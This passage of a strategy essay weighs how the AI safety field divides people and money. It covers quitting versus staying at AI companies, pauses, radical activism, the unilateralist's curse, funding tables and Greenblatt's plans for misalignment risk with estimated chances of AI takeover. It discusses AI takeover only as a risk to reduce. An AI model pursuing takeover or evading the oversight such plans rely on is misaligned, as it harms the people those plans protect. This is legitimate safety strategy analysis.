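Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Habryka, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, found it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Much of their disagreement about quitting follows from these estimates. Mowshowitz's view is closer to the second row of the table. He accepts that many of the good outcomes may come through Plan C, but expects that a moderate number of resignations would do the plan little harm and might even help it.

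Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He concluded that it leads to the same actions as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as possible, before anyone worse can. Any developer can reason this way, but if five companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark listed in the references to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. A company that believes this has a reason to speed up whenever it falls behind.

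Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a middle course between quitting and racing. A company would stop research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. It would keep its safety staff and lose only part of its lead. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Deciding when the pause has failed is difficult. Irving acknowledges that the evidence about rivals' intentions would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. The decision was easier in the pauses of 2026, because most of them ended when the company had fixed its own systems.

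The events of 2026 give some support to the case for staying. After Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI announced that it would allow at least some form of this too, as Mowshowitz noted in December. Here a rival seems to have copied a careful company's practice, as Karnofsky had hoped. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on the companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is because many of their staff want to do the right thing and managers are afraid of losing them.

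There is also evidence against staying. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, was about as close to the company's safety decisions as most employees get. He resigned in October, saying that the industry's current path was unacceptable and that its problems lay in its culture. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks Anthropic's technical staff are much more responsible, but he has also met people there who assume they will muddle through because they are more competent than their rivals.

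A careful company may also use its influence badly. According to Wiblin, Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt training only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their power to stop a dangerous model. If his account is right, the company that legislators are most likely to trust on safety was asking for a law that would make training very hard to halt.

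Exceptional researchers have more power in this dispute than anyone else, whether they stay at their companies or leave. Alexander suggests in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that worried staff should organise instead of leaving. He reckons good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are almost irreplaceable, so a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. The threat works only while they are employees, and only if managers believe they would leave. Resignations like Coxon's and Robinson's may therefore strengthen the people who stay by making the threat more believable.

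### Bold demands and modest ones

A call to halt AI could make a rule requiring yearly audits look moderate. It could also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme, including the people asking for audits. Sociologists call both radical flank effects, positive when the radicals help the moderates and negative when they harm them. Both can happen at once, for instance if voters become more willing to accept audits while a regulator stops talking to the people proposing them.

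AI safety's radical wing is small. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. The organisers asked each company to promise to stop AI research if every other company did the same. Alexander, in *Open Thread 424* (2026), considered the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness. A British group called Pull the Plug goes further and disrupts industry events, a tactic other AI campaigns have rejected, but it has only about 300 members. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

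On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old who had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. If a negative flank effect were strong, we would expect to see it after this attack. Yet the Illinois Senate passed its audit bill by a large majority less than six weeks later, and PauseAI's recruitment rose sharply in the summer. The attack therefore didn't ruin the moderates' chances, although we can't tell whether it reduced their support in ways these results don't show.

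Evidence for a positive effect is no better. The leading companies endorsed a slower pace the same week Sanders was drafting his ban, and a threat of prison may have made the request for outside evaluators seem mild. But the Hugging Face incident is a simpler explanation for their endorsement. A randomised message test could show whether news of a hunger strike changes public support for audits, but legislators' reactions matter more and are harder to test.

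Even a positive effect may disappoint people who want a halt because they think nothing less can prevent extinction. If their demand makes a weak rule, such as an audit requirement, look like a sensible compromise, the government may pass it and consider the matter closed. People who think audits are worth having will be pleased with that result.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks that people in her circle worry too much about bold demands going wrong. She argues that too little regulation would do vastly more harm than too much. She also thinks that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again if the benefits were as large as people expect, and that involving the public is not very dangerous.

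Habryka had used nuclear power to argue the opposite. Environmentalists turned people against it, although it might have served their goals, and he doubted that heavy regulation had made reactors safer. This history is encouraging for someone who mainly wants delay, because the campaign did slow the technology down, but discouraging for anyone who needs well-designed rules. Habryka feared that a law requiring transparent AI could make systems less transparent, and such a mistake might do harm without buying any time.

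### When the most optimistic person decides

Many of these conflicts get worse when people act independently. Suppose that even one approach to a certain head of government would do harm, equal to a loss of one unit, and that ten advisers are each considering it. Each adviser estimates the value honestly, but with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each has a 16% chance of acting, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%.

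This is the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is likely to be too high. This can happen even when nobody is foolish or selfish. The table shows how the problem grows with group size and compares two other ways of deciding.

| People considering the action | Harmful action goes ahead if anyone may act | Harmful action goes ahead if they act on their average estimate | Equally helpful action goes ahead if everyone must agree |
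|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% | 42% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.08% | 18% |
| 20 | 97% | Under 0.001% | 3% |

Pooling estimates almost eliminates the mistake, whereas giving everyone a veto would also block most good ideas. But pooling helps only if people's errors are independent. If all ten advisers make exactly the same error because they read the same mistaken essay, the harmful action goes ahead 16% of the time whether or not they consult one another.

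People who can't talk to each other can still learn from what others have decided not to do. Suppose an action is equally likely to have a value of +1 or -1. You estimate that it's positive, but you know that two equally competent people considered the action and decided against it. Your judgement cancels out one of theirs, which leaves one judgement against the action and only a 16% chance that it is good. If they didn't act because they were busy, you can't infer anything from their inaction.

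A broad portfolio makes the curse worse to the extent that it adds actions that one person can take alone and nobody can undo. Approaching a president, disrupting a conference and founding an AI company are examples. Most safety testing and security work is different, because a company has to accept the work before it has any effect and can usually reverse it later. Many alignment experiments are also harmless if they fail. A portfolio could therefore include dozens of testing and security projects without much danger from the curse, while ten independent groups lobbying the same minister might be too many. If each group had a 5% chance of offending the minister so badly that the others lost their access too, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did so.

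The time-and-talent view has this problem too. Much of the work of buying time is approaching powerful people, and Habryka was terrified by the thought of a community of 10,000 people attempting it. He did want people with good judgement to do somewhat more of it, and considered it one of the best things he could do himself. Leicht's proposal for many separate political groups carries the same risk, though it also means that one group's mistake doesn't commit the others to it.

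AI companies make the most consequential decisions of this kind, since the developer most confident that its next model is safe will be the first to build it. Competition law makes it hard for their managers to agree on a more cautious judgement. Alexander notes in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that agreements between unions attract less scrutiny. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a design that is harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do so first, staff at the two companies could ask each other whether that was true, and staff at both could refuse to build it.

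## How to divide people and money

Even if people can keep their activities from undermining one another, they still have to decide how many of them should do each kind of work and what donors should pay for. The right split depends partly on how many people and how much money the field already has.

### Who does the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's count for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Some of the increase probably comes from a fuller list of organisations, because the non-technical count grew fivefold in three years, while the analysis's estimated growth rate of roughly 30% a year would only have doubled it.

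Adding up the organisations by their main activity gives a rough division of the work:

| Main activity of the organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 120 |
| Testing models | 100 |
| Other technical research | 400 |
| Governance, including government offices | 220 |
| Policy research and forecasting | 180 |
| Advocacy | 80 |

These figures are approximate. For example, the count puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, although some do other work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and that the count misses many academics and Chinese groups. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought the figure of 25 for the institute was about four times too high.

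The count also predates the changes of 2026, when Anthropic alone moved dozens of engineers to safety and security. Other estimates are similar, though. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

### Who pays for it

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the following best guesses for the main donors, as of 1 November:

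| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
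| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

The total rises from about $570 million to $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Some of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. Longview has removed the page that mentioned $200 million, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", which also includes defences against biological threats.

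Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It provides more than half of the expected total, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it will likely commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million of the 2025 grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

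Money is growing much faster than the number of people. Donors gave roughly $500,000 for each full-time worker in 2025. If the workforce grew by 25% in 2026, the figure would be about $1.35 million per worker. Salaries and computing costs may have risen, and some grants cover several years, but good people and projects are probably now scarcer than money.

Someone also has to find those projects. A Coefficient Giving staff member argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation is short of people to investigate and create projects. It stopped inviting one kind of application so that its staff could look for founders to fill gaps that no good applicant had offered to address. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 75 people working on AI grants, or one for every $13 million Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

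A much smaller fund had the opposite problem. In July, grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 projects out of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing in that round. Funding 58 more at the same average grant size would have cost under $1.8 million, about a tenth of 1% of what donors expected to give that year. Even in a field with plenty of money, many small projects can go unfunded if too few people are choosing where it goes.

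### The 2022 proposal

Larsen and colleagues proposed raising the share of technical researchers working on buying time from about 20% to 40–60%. The field had around 300 technical researchers when they wrote, so 60 to 120 people would have had to switch, leaving 120 to 180 on alignment research instead of 240. They also wanted 20–40% of the people who recruit and organise for the field to work on buying time, up from about 10%.

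The field has since moved some way in this direction, mostly by adding new people. Non-technical workers made up about a quarter of the field in 2022 and 45% in 2025. Adding the roughly 100 people at organisations that test models brings the share to about 55%. But we can't conclude that the field carried out the proposal, because many people in governance don't aim to delay AI, and Larsen and colleagues proposed a share of alignment researchers, not of the whole field. The number of technical researchers also doubled, so the field didn't have to give up research to expand other work.

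### Making the last person equally useful everywhere

Economists' standard rule is to divide people and money so that one more person or dollar would add the same amount in every area. The amount added, given what others are already doing, is called marginal value. If one more person would achieve more in security than in advocacy, moving someone from advocacy to security helps, and moving more people keeps helping until an extra person would achieve the same in both.

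Imagine 1,000 people divided among alignment research (a), buying time (b), testing and security (s), and communication (c), with the total benefit given by

benefit = 0.4 ln(a) + 0.3 ln(b) + 0.2 ln(s) + 0.1 ln(c)

The weights are invented. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the people in an activity adds the same amount, so the eleventh person adds far more than the thousand-and-first. One more person adds about the activity's weight divided by the number of people already in it. This gain is 0.001 in all four activities when the numbers of people are proportional to the weights, at 400, 300, 200 and 100.

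The last column below gives the size of an ideally divided workforce that would achieve as much as each division.

| Alignment research | Buying time | Testing and security | Communication | Equivalent workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 899 |
| 550 | 400 | 25 | 25 | 711 |
| 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 558 |

An equal split, which takes no account of the weights, wastes only about a tenth of the workforce. Putting nearly everyone into research and delay wastes almost three-tenths, even though those two activities have 70% of the weight. In this model, people don't need to know the weights precisely, but they should avoid leaving any activity that matters badly understaffed.

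Under the formula, the 2022 proposal to give 40–60% of people to buying time is best if buying time deserves 40–60% of the weight and research is the only other activity. If the ideal share was 50% and the actual share was 20%, the 300 researchers achieved as much as 240 would have if ideally divided, so the proposal would have been worth about 60 extra researchers in 2022. If buying time deserved only 20% of the weight, moving to an equal split would have been like losing about 53 researchers.

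### When it is right to concentrate

The rule can fail when an activity has a threshold. Suppose alignment research achieves nothing with fewer than 700 people and gives a fixed benefit B with 700 or more, while the other three activities work as before. With 400 researchers, one more adds nothing, so someone applying the rule would move people out of research. Moving all 400 out would be an improvement, but so would moving another 300 in if B is large enough, so we have to compare the two complete plans.

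If nobody does research, the best division of people among the other three activities is 500, 333 and 167. With 700 people in research, those activities get 150, 100 and 50, and their total benefit falls by 0.72 units. Concentrating on research is therefore best if B is more than 0.72, which is slightly more than the 0.69 gained by doubling the whole workforce in the first example.

This supports the time-and-talent view if its proponents can show that alignment has such a threshold and that the field can reach it. However, nobody knows where the threshold would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 people, and that crossing it is worth one unit. Each additional researcher then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the field across it, so each adds an expected 0.001 units, however many researchers there already are. The best division is again 400, 300, 200 and 100.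 A threshold therefore justifies concentration mainly when people have a fairly good idea of where it is.

Persuasion may have a threshold too. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay from July 2026, policymakers rarely change their minds after one conversation and usually need to hear the same message several times from independent people. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. One small group may therefore achieve very little even if five would achieve a lot, so a funder who judges advocacy by the first group's results might give up too soon.

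### The epsilon fallacy

In his discussion with Larsen about buying time, Wentworth described a mistake he called the epsilon fallacy, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In his example, an inexperienced programmer spends a week making a slow program 0.3% faster and defends this as an improvement. It is one, but the programmer could have profiled the program, which means measuring which part was slow, and perhaps doubled its speed with much less effort.

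Halving the running time would take about 231 such weeks, or more than four years. It is a mistake to compare this work with doing nothing, because the programmer could have done something far better.

This is the best objection to the view that every little bit helps. Even if Karnofsky is right that each bit of work improves the odds somewhat, someone deciding whether to write a security standard needs to know whether it would help more than anything else they could do with that year. Larsen accepted the general point and thought he was probably making mistakes of this kind himself.

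But the analogy is imperfect, partly because a programmer can profile a program in minutes, whereas nobody can measure which activity most limits humanity's chance of survival. This uncertainty justifies spreading people across several activities only if they learn something by trying them or if adding people to one activity brings diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns are a stronger reply. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, 60 of them in one slow part. Making that part ten times as fast cuts the total to 46 seconds, 40 of which are spent in the rest of the program. The programmer should then work on the rest. Similarly, a field of 1,000 people is large enough for the best use of the next person to change many times, so several activities may deserve people at once even if one was clearly the best place for the first hundred.

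Wentworth's advice to look for the slow part is still useful. The essay on political will applies it and concludes that companies are failing to use methods they already have. It cites ratings by SaferAI, in which Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 35%, while a company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once thought that alignment would need brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right, the slow part is adoption, though his measures may not be enough for AI far beyond human level.

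People disagree about what is in shortest supply, and it is suspicious that each finds the shortage in their own line of work. The political will essay, written by someone who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, finds too little advocacy. A grantmaker finds too few grantmakers, and Kidd, himself a founder, finds too few founders. All three may be right, since people often notice a shortage because they work where it occurs. But each would benefit from being believed, so a funder should ask people in other jobs before acting on any of these claims.

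### Comparative advantage

The formula treated all 1,000 people as interchangeable, but moving a researcher into communication helps only if they can communicate. Suppose Ana can produce ten units of research or four of outreach in a year, while Ben can produce one of research or two of outreach. If the units are equally valuable, the pair produces 12 when Ana does research and Ben does outreach, but only five if they swap roles.

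Ana is better than Ben at both research and outreach, but Ben should do the outreach because he gives up only half a unit of research for each unit of outreach, while she would give up two and a half. Economists call this comparative advantage. This division of work makes sense as long as a unit of outreach is worth between half a unit and two and a half units of research. If it were worth less, both should do research, and if it were worth more, both should do outreach.

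Larsen and colleagues based much of their proposal on such differences. They thought alignment research needs people who can produce and formalise new ideas, work with very little guidance, and put up with being confused for long periods. Buying time makes more use of people who can strengthen existing ideas, design experiments, respond to feedback and understand how mainstream machine-learning researchers think.

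They also considered the objection that people solve problems by working on them, not by avoiding the hard part and hoping somebody else will do it. They replied that anyone with a promising approach to the core of alignment should continue. But they thought many others had been pushed into technical research and still had no promising ideas after years of trying. The field loses little if those people leave alignment research. This argument supports moving particular people better than it supports any fixed percentage.

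### Greenblatt's five plans

The best division also depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) describes a range of situations, with a Plan E for the worst.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
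| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company, which spends its lead on alignment | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Plan A allows time for extensive research and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. Under Plan C, the company hurries to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the remaining safety work, even if the methods are makeshift. The team in Plan D has the same aim but can use only what its employer allows. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is trying to make AI safe, so the main task is to create more political will.

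Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies are especially important.

To see how someone might reach that conclusion, suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and Plan A has a 10% chance (both chances are invented). Reducing the risk under Plan D from 45% to 40% lowers the overall risk by two percentage points, while removing all the risk under Plan A lowers it by only 0.7 points. Work that helps under a bad plan can therefore be more valuable than perfecting a good plan that probably won't happen.

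The political will essay objects that this treats political will as fixed, when people could try to increase it. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points, so advocates would have to move just over five points to match the two-point gain from better work under Plan D. According to the essay, Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19%, which means advocates would have to move nearly eight points. Smaller steps, such as from D to C, would also help.

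The main disagreement is over whether advocates can move that much probability. The essay counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AI beyond human control or artificial general intelligence, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023. But that is only 7% of Congress, and the essay estimates that only about three of them have the higher level of commitment that leads to serious legislation.

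The essay estimates that American AI governance had about 203 researchers and 56 advocates in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. It calls for at least as many advocates as researchers, and possibly three times as many. To reach equal numbers, about 73 researchers could switch to advocacy, or the field could hire about 147 more advocates. Hiring avoids losing research and seems easier to justify now that funding is growing so fast, but only if enough people can do the job well.

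Plan A needs a lot of preparation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the political will essay, this depends on the two countries reaching an agreement by 2029. One reader of the scenario thought it assumed too readily that politicians would adopt the safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and expected a government that took the danger seriously to seize the AI companies. Someone working towards Plan A would therefore have to start several years before anyone knows whether it is possible.

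### If dangerous AI arrives sooner or later

Some activities take years to pay off. Suppose a researcher can either do research until dangerous AI arrives or spend the first year training two people, who begin work at the start of the third year and are each as productive as the researcher.

| Years left | Person-years of research without training anyone | Person-years after training two people |
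|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |

Training is worthwhile if more than two and a half years remain. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2029. On that forecast, a programme that starts in 2027 and takes three years to produce results has only about an even chance of producing them in time.

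A year of work is probably worth more if time is short, since fewer people will ever contribute, so the table probably overstates the case for planning for a late arrival. It shows training gaining 15 person-years if there are ten years left and losing only one if there are two. But a field of 1,000 that grows by 25% a year does 2,250 person-years of work in two years and about 33,000 in ten. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year is worth about 15 times as much in the short case, and the gain and the loss almost exactly cancel if the two cases are equally likely.

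Timing could also affect the division. People can plan better for the near future because they know more about it, such as which companies will lead and who will govern. It is also easier to switch from urgent work to slower work than the reverse. But a community or an international agreement can take many years to build, and later effort can't make up for a late start.

The best division also depends on beliefs about the overall danger. Someone who expects AI to turn out fine in most cases may believe that most of the risk comes from it arriving unusually early, before anybody is ready, and should prepare for that. People who think disaster is almost certain if AI comes soon may instead place their hope in a late arrival and invest in work that takes longer.

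If dangerous AI is a year or two away, the best investments are probably security, internal rules at AI companies, and alignment methods that a small team can use immediately. Work on American policy can help over almost any period. Training students, developing new theories, and policy work in China and in smaller countries look better if there are five or ten years left.

Delay is useful in either case, and under the break-even rule it looks better as the date approaches. With 1,000 researchers, the break-even delay falls from 1.8 days when five years remain to about nine hours when one year remains. But companies close to a very valuable product may be harder to slow down.

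### What a funder, an organisation and an individual should do

The advice to keep a broad portfolio applies to the field as a whole. One person among 1,100 can't noticeably change how useful the next recruit to any activity would be, so they have no reason to divide their week in the same proportions as the field. They should choose whichever job makes the largest difference, given their skills and what others are doing. Two people with the same opinion of AI may rightly choose differently. An engineer who already works at a leading AI company is well placed to help if AI arrives soon, while a 17-year-old can do very little in that case and should prepare for AI arriving later.

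An individual should also compare themselves with whoever would otherwise do the job. Someone slightly better than the next applicant for a popular research post adds only that difference, while nearly all the work someone does in a neglected job may be work that would otherwise not get done. The political will essay mentions a similar argument by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, who thinks many people about to join research organisations would achieve more by joining or founding organisations that build the field.

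An organisation usually has to specialise, because a team needs several people with related skills to do anything well. A testing group with 30 staff shouldn't move ten of them into advocacy just because the field has too few advocates. Whether an organisation should avoid duplicating others depends on its work. Researchers gain most from trying something new, but policymakers may need to hear the same advice from several independent groups before they act on it. Those groups still have to consult one another, because a clumsy approach by one could end access to policymakers for all of them.

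Large funders can apply the equal-value rule most directly. Coefficient Giving is big enough to change how the whole field divides people and money, so it needs to compare very different activities and notice when extra money in one of them starts to achieve less. It should also take its own delays into account. For some of its open calls, it sets a limit of three months for a decision, which is 8% of the time left if dangerous AI is three years away. Manifund reports that BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Quick decisions are most valuable for grants that are small and easy to stop, and a funder can reserve slower checks for projects that could do lasting harm.

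A donor with $100,000 is in much the same position as an individual worker. Their gift is too small to change what the next dollar would achieve in most activities, so they can give all of it to the best project they can find. They may do particularly well with projects that a large funder is too busy to investigate or can't support without appearing to have a conflict of interest. A donor who doesn't know enough to judge such projects could pay someone more knowledgeable to look for them.
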